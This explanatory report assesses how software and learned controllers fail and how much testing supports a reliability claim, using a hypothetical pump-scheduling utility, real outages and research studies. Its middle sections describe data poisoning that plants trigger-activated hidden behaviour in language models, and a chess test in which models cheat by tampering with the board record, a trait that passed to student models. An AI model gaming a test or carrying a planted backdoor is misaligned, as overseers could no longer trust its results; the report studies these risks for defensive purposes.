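The third fault was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. To write text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving code picks one from the most likely. In December 2024 engineers found that this code sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found the cause: two parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens first. In late August 2025 they deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed the compiler bug, which affected a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens and made it return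 completely wrong results in some configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, spot checks and initial releases to small groups didn't reveal the faults. The model often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its overall score barely moved. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

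The first of these reasons applies to pumps as well. The hypothetical utility's controller issues 5,760 commands a day, one per station every five minutes. If 0.8% were bad, there would be about 46 bad commands a day (both figures are invented). Water stored in the reservoirs would absorb the effects of most of these, and they might not show up in a monthly report on energy use or average pressure. The utility has to count bad commands directly, as in Claim A, because the results customers notice can stay good for weeks.

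### The same failures without a learned component

In October 2025, software that people had written as explicit rules caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of a database service that many other AWS services depend on. This outage is separate from a disputed AWS outage involving an AI coding agent.

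One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates would continue if one failed. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the region. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so people had to repair it.

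The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. and engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued until 2:20 p.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Later, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings arrived and repeatedly removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off automatic removal.

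AWS's customer-support site had a smaller failure during the outage because its fallback did not start. The site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond. The system did respond, but with wrong information, so the site locked out legitimate users.

A utility that rejected machine learning and wrote its own pump-scheduling rules would keep many of the same risks. At both Cloudflare and AWS, automation spread a bad file or plan faster than people could understand it, and a harmless-looking change in timing or permissions broke an old assumption. Running several copies of the same program didn't help AWS, because the copies interfered with each other.

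Learned components seem to add difficulty mainly in detecting incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). This is good evidence of a gap, but machine learning does not account for all of it, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools built for other services.

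### Counts of real faults

Researchers have tried to establish which defects are common by reading bug reports. *TopoMap* (2025) summarises three early studies. Zhang and colleagues collected 175 faults, Islam and colleagues collected 447, and Humbatova and colleagues combined online reports with expert interviews to build a taxonomy. This early work is now mostly of historical interest, but the taxonomy, from 2020, is still in use. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts faults under the taxonomy's headings, which include the model, its training, its inputs and its programming interfaces.

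Newer studies are larger and look more at software that runs finished models. Liu and colleagues found that 65% of the 929 bugs they studied caused crashes and 13% caused unexpected output. The programs' own functions accounted for 41% of causes, the environment (such as incompatible chips or versions) for 29% and configuration for 23%. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined 849 issues in software that spreads a model across many chips. The leading causes were configuration errors, misused interfaces and incompatible components. Managing versions and dependencies accounted for 37% of fixes.

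Much of the apparent disagreement between these two rankings may come from how the researchers chose their cases. Liu and colleagues excluded problems caused by users misusing the software. Ma and colleagues did nearly the reverse, excluding problems that developers had solved by changing the framework's code. A utility that buys a framework and configures it itself is exposed to both groups of faults, so neither ranking is a good guide to where its defects will be.

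The largest recent collection, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), starts from 13,602 documented faults in 40 agentic systems. In *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) tried to reproduce 770 bugs from 105 AI projects and succeeded with 652. They also cite an earlier finding that only 18.5% of the faults examined in older collections met a standard of realism, another reason to treat the early counts with caution.

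Shah and colleagues warn that their percentages describe their dataset rather than AI software in general. The same caution applies to the other counts from public bug reports. Someone has to notice a fault before reporting it, so these counts probably understate silent errors. They also don't include how many hours the software ran, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A utility can use the reported faults as a list of things to test, but the counts can't support Claim A.

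### Checks on code and data supply

**Input validation** rejects data that can't be right, such as a negative water level, a reading from an hour ago or a file with duplicate rows. It takes little work and would have caught Cloudflare's file before distribution. But Cloudflare's proxy did check the file's size, and it crashed because it had no safe response when the check failed. Each check therefore needs a stated response, such as keeping the last good file and alerting an operator. The check also has to run when the data is used. In the AWS failure, the check was out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Validation misses plausible errors. For example, a sensor reading of 3.0 metres when the water is at 2.5 will pass any reasonable range check.

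**Replay** means running recorded readings through a new version and comparing its commands with the old version's. This is a good way to find a changed unit or a swapped column. It can't show how the plant would have responded, because the recorded levels reflect the old version's commands. It can also miss defects that depend on what the program did earlier. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) studies such bugs, which arise because compilers keep and reuse earlier work. Testing each reading in a fresh program wouldn't reveal them. Even known bugs can be hard to reproduce. Of the 118 that Shah and colleagues couldn't reproduce, 46 needed hardware, data or other resources they didn't have. The other 72 either didn't show the reported behaviour or were affected by changed versions or randomness.

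**Comparison across hardware** runs the same inputs through the code on the production chip and through a simple reference version, usually on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's engineers found that code which triggered the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so this comparison can expose such a bug if the test includes a configuration that triggers it. Finding that configuration is hard. Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on known PyTorch compiler bugs, and together the tools detected only 33.8% of them. Testers must also allow for small rounding differences between chips, and too large an allowance can hide a real error. The comparison also won't reveal errors in the data-preparation code if both versions receive the same wrong input.

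**Limits on how fast a configuration spreads** give people time to notice a problem before it reaches every site. Cloudflare introduced its permission change gradually, but the feature file that depended on it spread everywhere within minutes, so the limit has to cover data files as well as code. The hypothetical utility could send each new file to one station for a day before sending it to the other 19. That would catch a file that crashes the controller on loading. It would probably miss a defect that causes one unsafe command per 1,000 station-hours, because such a defect has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 24 station-hours (these figures are also invented). A slow release also delays urgent repairs, so operators need a faster route for those, with its own checks.

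**Rollback drills** test whether staff can return to an earlier version quickly. Rollback is often the best first response because it doesn't require anyone to understand the defect. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents they studied but that code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, since engineers under time pressure preferred quicker measures such as rollback. Rollback works only if engineers know which change to reverse, and Anthropic's engineers at first couldn't connect the complaints to any particular release. Systems that depend on the software may also take longer to recover than the software itself. After Cloudflare replaced its file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard for most of another hour. A water utility could similarly have to refill all its drained reservoirs at once, so a drill should measure the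 time until pressure and storage are back to normal rather than until the old version is running.

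## Defects learned from data, objectives and other models

A utility's controller can issue bad commands even if the code around it has no bugs, because the fitted numbers in the model file can also be wrong. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples or score well on an objective, which is a formula for how good a result is. No programmer writes the resulting flaw, and usually no single number in the file contains it. Calling such a defect inherited means that the model behaves badly because of what engineers trained it on, and that it would probably stop if they corrected that material and retrained it.

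A model can reproduce a flaw in its training examples, optimize an objective that omits something its owner wanted, lack examples of rare conditions, or pick up a trait from another model used to train it. These defects need different remedies. For example, ten more years of logs won't correct a bad habit that all the operators share, and more data of any kind won't fix a badly written objective.

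### Early evidence from models that write code

Researchers have mostly measured copied flaws in models that write software. Public code archives record both a bug and its later fix, so researchers can check which of the two a model writes.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that were easy to complete insecurely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs completed with Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. Copilot writes the most likely continuation of the code so far, and in public code that continuation is sometimes insecure. The researchers deliberately chose risky situations, so the 40% figure doesn't describe ordinary programming.

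Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, ran a more direct test with 16,899 one-statement bugs that programmers had made in public Java projects and later fixed. They gave each language model the code leading up to the bug and compared its continuation with the buggy and fixed statements. The largest version of Codex, the model family behind Copilot, wrote the exact bug in 26% of cases and the exact fix in 13%. Most of its remaining answers were wrong in some other way.

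Codex may not have memorised the bugs it reproduced. The bug and the fix often differ by a single word, and the wrong word came naturally to a human programmer, so a model that had never seen the project might make the same mistake. Codex also assigned about the same probability to the bugs as to the fixes. When the researchers added an automatically generated comment above the line, Codex wrote almost as many fixes as bugs. This suggests that it had learned both versions and that small cues determined which one it wrote.

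Flaws in the surrounding code can lead a model to write flawed code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that models completed programs significantly worse when the existing part contained a potential bug. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 historical Java bugs. On average, the models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical bug. For GPT-4o, the share was 83%. The researchers compared the text of the lines and didn't run the programs. Developers have since replaced all seven models with stronger ones.

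### Coding agents in 2026

Today's coding agents read a whole project, edit its files and run tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had six agents rewrite code affected by 150 real vulnerabilities at three scales, from a single function to a whole source tree. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, 74–91% of the results worked. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of the 450 tasks. Security experts examined 120 of the failures and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rebuilt the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies.

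The benchmark's designers favoured difficult cases, so an agent would probably do better on everyday work. Some of the designers also belong to the team that makes Qwen, one of the models tested, although Qwen ranked in the middle. For comparison with ordinary use, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. Python had the worst result of the languages. Scanners miss some weaknesses, and without the same count for human code, the figure doesn't show whether the tools are worse than the people they assist.

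The best evidence that coding agents copy flaws comes from an experiment that varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was sound or flawed. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code at the sites of 20 known flaws in real C and C++ projects and asked five agents to write it again under both conditions. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed the gap but didn't close it for any of them. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but it appeared in all five agents.

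In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need for the task. The gap between working next to sound applications and working next to flawed ones was only 7.8 points, and kinds of flaw that couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference. Agents seem to copy flaws mainly when the flawed code looks like a useful example for the task.

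This copying happens while the agent works, so better training data alone may not prevent it. If the hypothetical utility asked an agent to base the sensor code for a new pumping station on the code at the other 20, and that code mixed up two pressure units, the new station's code would probably have the same error.

### Learning from operators' logs

A controller that learns from operators' logs copies what the operators did, which may differ from what the utility told them to do. The hypothetical utility's written rule is to start a second pump when a reservoir falls to 3.0 metres, but at night its operators wait until 2.5 metres because the neighbours complain about the noise. If the controller's inputs include the time of day, it will learn to wait at night too. If they don't, and half the logged starts happened at night, it will learn to start the pump at about 2.75 metres, the average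 of the two levels.

The operators' habit may have been safe because they could make exceptions, such as starting the pump early on a hot evening when they saw demand rising. The controller learns when they usually acted but may not have the information they used to make those exceptions. Logs also omit many of the reasons for operators' actions. If an operator stopped a pump because a technician phoned about a leak, the log shows only that the pump stopped, and the controller may associate the stop with whatever the sensors read at that moment.

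Many errors in logs do no lasting harm, however, because random ones tend to average out. Suppose the correct starting level is c and the operators' logged levels are

c + b + e,

where b is a bias they all share and e is a random error that averages zero. A model fitted to n similar entries learns roughly c + b, while the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the operators typically start the pump 0.4 metres too high or too low at random, 400 entries reduce that error to about 0.4/√400 = 0.02 metres. The night shift's bias of half a metre would remain after four million entries.

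More data makes a model copy its source more closely, including the source's consistent mistakes. A supplier who says that the errors in its data average out needs to show that they are random within each important condition, because errors that cancel over a year may all be in the same direction during a heatwave.

### Wrong labels and planted examples

Some models learn from labels, which are the answers attached to examples, such as "burst main" for a set of pressure readings. The people who write labels make mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people reviewed them. Correcting the errors didn't change how the models ranked.

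That is reassuring for a utility choosing between two models, but it doesn't help one that wants to know how often a model is wrong. If 3.3% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 examples are wrong, a perfect model would appear to make 330 mistakes, and a model that had learned the same labelling mistakes would appear to make none. The utility couldn't use such a test set to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

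At the hypothetical utility, staff might label every sudden pressure drop at one old station as a sensor fault because the sensor there used to fail often. A model trained on these labels would learn to ignore real bursts at that station, and it would still pass a test that used labels from the same staff.

People can also plant bad examples deliberately, which is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that 100 were too few. The largest model had trained on more than 20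 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour.

Before this result, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer. The result undermines any assurance of the form "99.99% of our data is clean". It is less clear how far it applies to pumps, because the experiments covered only language models. A utility's training data also comes from its own sensors and logs rather than the public web, so an attacker would need access to those or to a contractor who handles them.

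### Badly stated objectives

A model can have flawless examples and still behave badly if the objective leaves something out. Wu and colleagues repeated the coding benchmark for four agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code, which gives a rough measure of how much an omission can matter. The share of working and secure results rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two others, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So three of the agents could have avoided many of the vulnerabilities if asked. Even then, most of the results were still insecure or didn't work, so the omission was only part of the problem.

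An objective can also be easier to satisfy by cheating than by doing the work. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses a chess test in which a language model plays against an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the record of the board. A standard Qwen model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, although nobody had trained it to.

A pump controller needs no such ingenuity to exploit its objective. Suppose the hypothetical utility trains its controller to minimise electricity costs while keeping the average pressure across the 20 stations at 40 metres or more (engineers often give pressure as the height of water it could support). Pumping water up to one hilltop district costs the most. The controller can save money by letting the pressure there fall to 12 metres and keeping the other 19 stations at 41.5. The average is then

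(19 × 41.5 + 12) / 20 ≈ 40.03 metres,

so the controller meets its target while the hilltop taps run at a trickle. (All these figures are invented.) More data wouldn't help, because the controller is already doing well on the objective it has. The utility should have set a minimum for every station.

Training in a simulator adds another source of error, because the controller learns what works in the simulator. The utility's simulator might, for example, ignore the pressure surge and wear that each pump start causes. A controller that learns there by trial and error may learn to save electricity by switching a pump on and off at alternate five-minute steps, or six starts an hour. If the real motor can tolerate only four (again an invented figure), the controller will damage it.

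Training selects whatever scores best in the simulator, so the simulator's random errors do not average out as errors in logs can. Suppose that 100 pumping schedules actually cost the same, but the simulator misjudges the cost of each by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The schedule that looks cheapest will appear about 5% cheaper than it is, because it is the one whose cost the simulator underestimated most. A supplier's simulated savings are therefore likely to be too high even if the simulator is right on average.

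### Too few examples of rare conditions

Missing examples are hard to notice because a model can do well on average without them. Over three years, the hypothetical utility's stations receive about 6.3 million commands. In an invented case where two mains burst in that time and each affects one station for four hours, only 96 of the commands concern a burst. A model could get all 96 wrong and still give the correct command 99.998% of the time.

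The supplier should report the number of separate events as well as the number of records. The 96 records come from only two bursts, and successive readings from the same burst are very similar. Two bursts can't show how the pressure would behave if a main broke in another district or during a storm.

The poisoning experiments show that a large language model can learn from a few hundred consistent examples among a vast number of others. This suggests, though only by analogy, that a controller might learn to handle rare events from a modest number of good examples if they are consistent and easy to tell apart from normal operation. The utility could collect such examples from other utilities, older paper records or a simulator. It also needs to protect the examples in its own logs, because engineers often delete extreme readings, assuming a sensor was faulty, and can delete the few records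 of real emergencies with them.

### Traits passed between models

Engineers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, for example to get a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware. The student copies mistakes that are visible in the teacher's outputs. Researchers have found that it can also pick up traits that nobody can see in those outputs, an effect they call subliminal learning.

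In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also tended to name owls as its favourite animal, provided both models started from the same base model (the general-purpose model that engineers adapt for a task).

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher can pass on more complicated behaviour in this way. They made a teacher cheat in the chess test and trained students on number lists it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists alone doesn't explain the increase. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did the same for 23.5% of such prompts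 and never for prompts with male names.

Transfer had limits, however. When the researchers tried to pass on the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network, a student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but not how to produce correct ones. It made partial progress only when it was also given the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next words.

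The effect is much weaker between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed preferences for animals between small language models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. When teacher and student had different designs, only 14% did. Among the students that did, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when the models were the same and 2.5 when their designs differed.

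Other results also suggest that the effect is weak or absent between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, but the researchers trained only one student in each setting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen and an OLMo model. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer without it.

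Nobody has shown that any of this happens in a pump controller. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that earlier work covered only language models, although Tang and colleagues cite one study of a toy network. For a utility, the ordinary copying of visible mistakes is a more immediate problem. Suppose its engineers train a small controller on the commands of a larger one that starts the standby pump too late in frost. The small controller will learn to start it late too. If the engineers delete every frosty day from the training data, the small controller will have no examples of frost. It might still learn the late start through subliminal learning, particularly if both controllers began as copies of the same network.

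### Filtering, feedback and review

Deleting bad examples works best when someone can recognise them and replace them with good ones. In the web-application experiment by Sun and colleagues, secure neighbouring code raised the share of secure results by 4.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, so agents copied good practice as well as bad. Telling the agents to be careful made them less likely to copy flaws, but they also learned less from sound code.

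Feedback from the real system can correct flaws that no filter would catch. A controller that started by imitating the night shift could learn to start the pump earlier if its objective penalised low reservoirs and it received the actual levels each morning. This works only for consequences that someone measures and that happen often enough to learn from. A utility also can't let a controller cause dangerous pressure losses in order to learn from them.

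Models can find flaws as well as copy them. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, and on average the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Human developers had originally introduced these flaws into real projects and missed them. The agents may have seen the published fixes in training. The researchers also asked only about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code.

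The three agents rarely mentioned the flaws when nobody asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about them in 11.8% of its final responses to the vulnerable tasks, and the other two never did. A utility that uses agents to write code should therefore make the review a separate step. Using a different model for the review may help, since Wu and colleagues found that at least one of their six agents succeeded on 44% of tasks, while the best single agent succeeded on 25.1%.

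### What a buyer should ask for

A model is likely to inherit a flaw that is consistent, relevant to its task and compatible with a good score in training. The night shift's late starts meet all three conditions. The model is much less likely to inherit errors that are random, that concern something it never has to do, or that reliable feedback contradicts. A buyer usually can't tell which of these conditions apply by inspecting the model file, so the buyer needs records from the supplier and a test for each suspected flaw.

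| Suspected flaw | Record to ask for | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Copied habits | Source and dates of the data, whose decisions it contains, and what the supplier deleted | Compare commands with the written rules in situations where operators departed from them |
| Wrong labels | A label audit with the sample size, the reviewers and the errors found in each condition | Have an independent person relabel a random sample, including cases where model and label agree |
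| Badly stated objective | The exact formula, with its weights and limits | Check the worst station and the worst hour as well as the average |
| Missing rare conditions | The number of separate events of each kind | Use events that the supplier kept out of training |
| Simulator errors | The simulator's version and how it compares with plant measurements | Check the learned commands against equipment limits that the simulator leaves out |
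| Traits from other models | The name and version of every base model and teacher | Repeat the situations in which those models are known to fail |
| Planted examples | Who could change the data, and a log of changes | Compare the data with protected original copies |

Defects caused by planted training examples are the hardest to find by testing the model, because the hidden behaviour may appear only with an input that no tester tries. Protecting the training data is more useful against these defects than adding tests.

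Some suppliers won't be able to fill in the whole table. A company that adapts someone else's base model may know the model's name and version but not its training data. This gap matters less for a small pump controller that the supplier trained from scratch on the utility's own logs, and there the buyer can reasonably make a complete table a condition of purchase. If the supplier uses an outside model, the contract should require notice whenever that model changes, because a new base model can introduce flaws that the buyer had no reason to test for earlier.

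## How much failure-free operation a claim needs

Code checks and supplier records can uncover particular defects, but they don't give a failure rate. To support Claim A or Claim B, the hypothetical utility has to run the controller, count its failures and calculate the lowest failure rate the count supports. For very rare events, the operating time needed is usually longer than anyone can wait.

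### The zero-failure calculation

Assume that the controller fails at a constant rate λ and that a failure in one hour makes a failure in any other hour neither more nor less likely. The chance of no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). Under the definition of 95% confidence, a controller whose true rate equals the bound, λ₀, should pass the test at most 5% of the time. The test therefore has to be long enough that

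e^(−λ₀T) = 0.05, which gives T = −ln(0.05)/λ₀ ≈ 3.0/λ₀.

A controller with a higher rate is even less likely to pass. Claim A's invented bound is one unsafe command per 10,000 station-hours, so T is about 29,960 station-hours, which the 20 stations accumulate in 62 days. Claim B needs 1,000 times as much, about 30 million station-hours, which would take the same stations 171 years.

A failure during the test doesn't refute the claim, but the test must then run longer. Let m = λ₀T be the expected number of failures for a controller whose failure rate is exactly at the bound. The probability that such a controller fails at most once is e^(−m)(1 + m), which drops to 5% when m is 4.74. The probability that it fails at most twice is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2), which drops to 5% when m is 6.30.

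| Failures allowed | m | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 29,960 station-hours (62 days) | 30 million station-hours (171 years) |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,440 station-hours (99 days) | 47 million station-hours (271 years) |
| 2 | 6.30 | 62,960 station-hours (131 days) | 63 million station-hours (359 years) |

The utility has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. If it allows none at first but extends the test to 99 days when one occurs, the probability that a controller exactly at the bound passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test again to 131 days after a second failure raises it to 9.4%.

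A controller that meets the claim can also fail the test. One that issues unsafe commands at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 62 days without one, and a controller with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Allowing one unsafe command over 99 days raises these chances to 31% and 92%. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a controller whose rate is several times lower than the permitted one.

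Test conditions also have to resemble future operating conditions, so the utility would have to match them to a whole year's operational profile.

### Twenty stations in one storm

All 20 stations run the same model file, so counting 480 station-hours a day as if they came from 20 separate trials overstates the evidence. If the model mishandles the falling pressure and erratic sensor readings of a storm, it will probably do so at every station the storm reaches. If all 20 stations come through one storm safely, that shows the model can handle that storm, but it is much less evidence than coming through 20 different storms.

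Suppose four storms occur during the test, each reaches all 20 stations, and nothing goes wrong (invented figures again). If the utility counts 80 separate successes, it can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in at most 3.7% of such cases. Counting each storm as a single success raises that limit to 53% of storms.

The same problem affects the length of the test. If the stations always failed together, each day would provide 24 independent hours instead of 480, and Claim A would need 3.4 years of operation without failure. Even 3.4 years may be too short, because successive hours of one storm are also alike. Counting station-hours is reasonable for local faults such as a stuck sensor, which usually affects only one station. The utility could therefore count station-hours for local faults and whole events for storms, heatwaves and regional power cuts, and report both.

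### The limits of testing

Claim B is modest by aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

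Nobody can confirm such a rate by running the system and waiting for it to fail. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, engineers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

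Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Finding only the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would have taken tens of thousands of years for one program and hundreds of thousands for the others. Frequent bugs tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in data from a command and control system. At its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

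Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once per 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times per 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't show that the versions fail independently. If they actually failed together once per 100,000 hours, a year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. The utility would have the same problem if it divided Claim B between the controller and its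 safety limits.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. It was of little use to them because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but it may apply to a pump controller. At one command per station every five minutes, Claim B's 30 million station-hours contain about 360 million commands. Assuming, for illustration, that a computer could simulate and check each command in a tenth of a second, 20 computers would finish in about three weeks.

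The utility therefore has enough computing time to support Claim B, but its simulator would also have to produce storms, sensor faults and burst mains in realistic forms and proportions. Something would then have to judge whether each result was safe, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than running the program. A hazard that the simulator leaves out won't appear however many commands the utility runs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

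Littlewood and Strigini arrive at a similar limit by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and has seen t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. So after 62 days without an unsafe command, the utility would have an even chance of another 62 clean days, but only about a 15% chance of a clean year. An observer would need to see a billion hours of safe operation before giving even odds to another billion. Anyone who wants to claim much more than the record supports must already have a strong belief in the system's reliability before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

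### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe how RAND researchers worked it out in 2016. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its maker needs

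3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The distance grows quickly once fatalities occur, as they will in any large fleet. RAND's figure for showing that the cars are 20% safer than people was about 5 billion miles.

These figures are based on road mileage alone. They leave out anything engineers learn before a car reaches the road, such as proof that its emergency braking works. Zhao and colleagues wanted to include such knowledge without biasing the answer.

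### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually include earlier knowledge through Bayesian inference. They first write down a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then update it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, so they often pick a mathematically convenient curve. That choice can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures, though it hardly matters when they contain many.

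Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a lower bound on the failure rate and a probability, θ, that the rate is at or below an engineering goal, ε. For a car, the lower bound might reflect tyre failures that no software could prevent. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements.

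The assessor then looks for the prior that fits the two statements but gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a test without failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior has only two possible failure rates. It gives probability θ to the goal itself, the highest rate that still meets it, and the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above p, the bound in the claim. The second rate is just above p because, among controllers that miss the bound, one that barely misses it is the most likely to pass the test without a failure.

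Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n miles or hours without failure:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

where 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues take the human fatality rate as the bound and set the goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the car meets this goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1. The test therefore has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9 ≈ 2.1, which takes

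ln(2.1) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

without a fatality, a quarter of RAND's distance. An assessor who is only 10% confident at the start needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. (The comparison is loose, because this 95% is the probability that the claim is true, and RAND's is not.)

The same formula applies to the water utility. In the table below, the goal is again 100 times stricter than each claim, and all the figures are invented.

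| Confidence in the goal before the test | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 days | 296 years |
| 50% | 62 days | 170 years |
| 90% | 16 days | 43 years |
| 95% | No test needed | No test needed |

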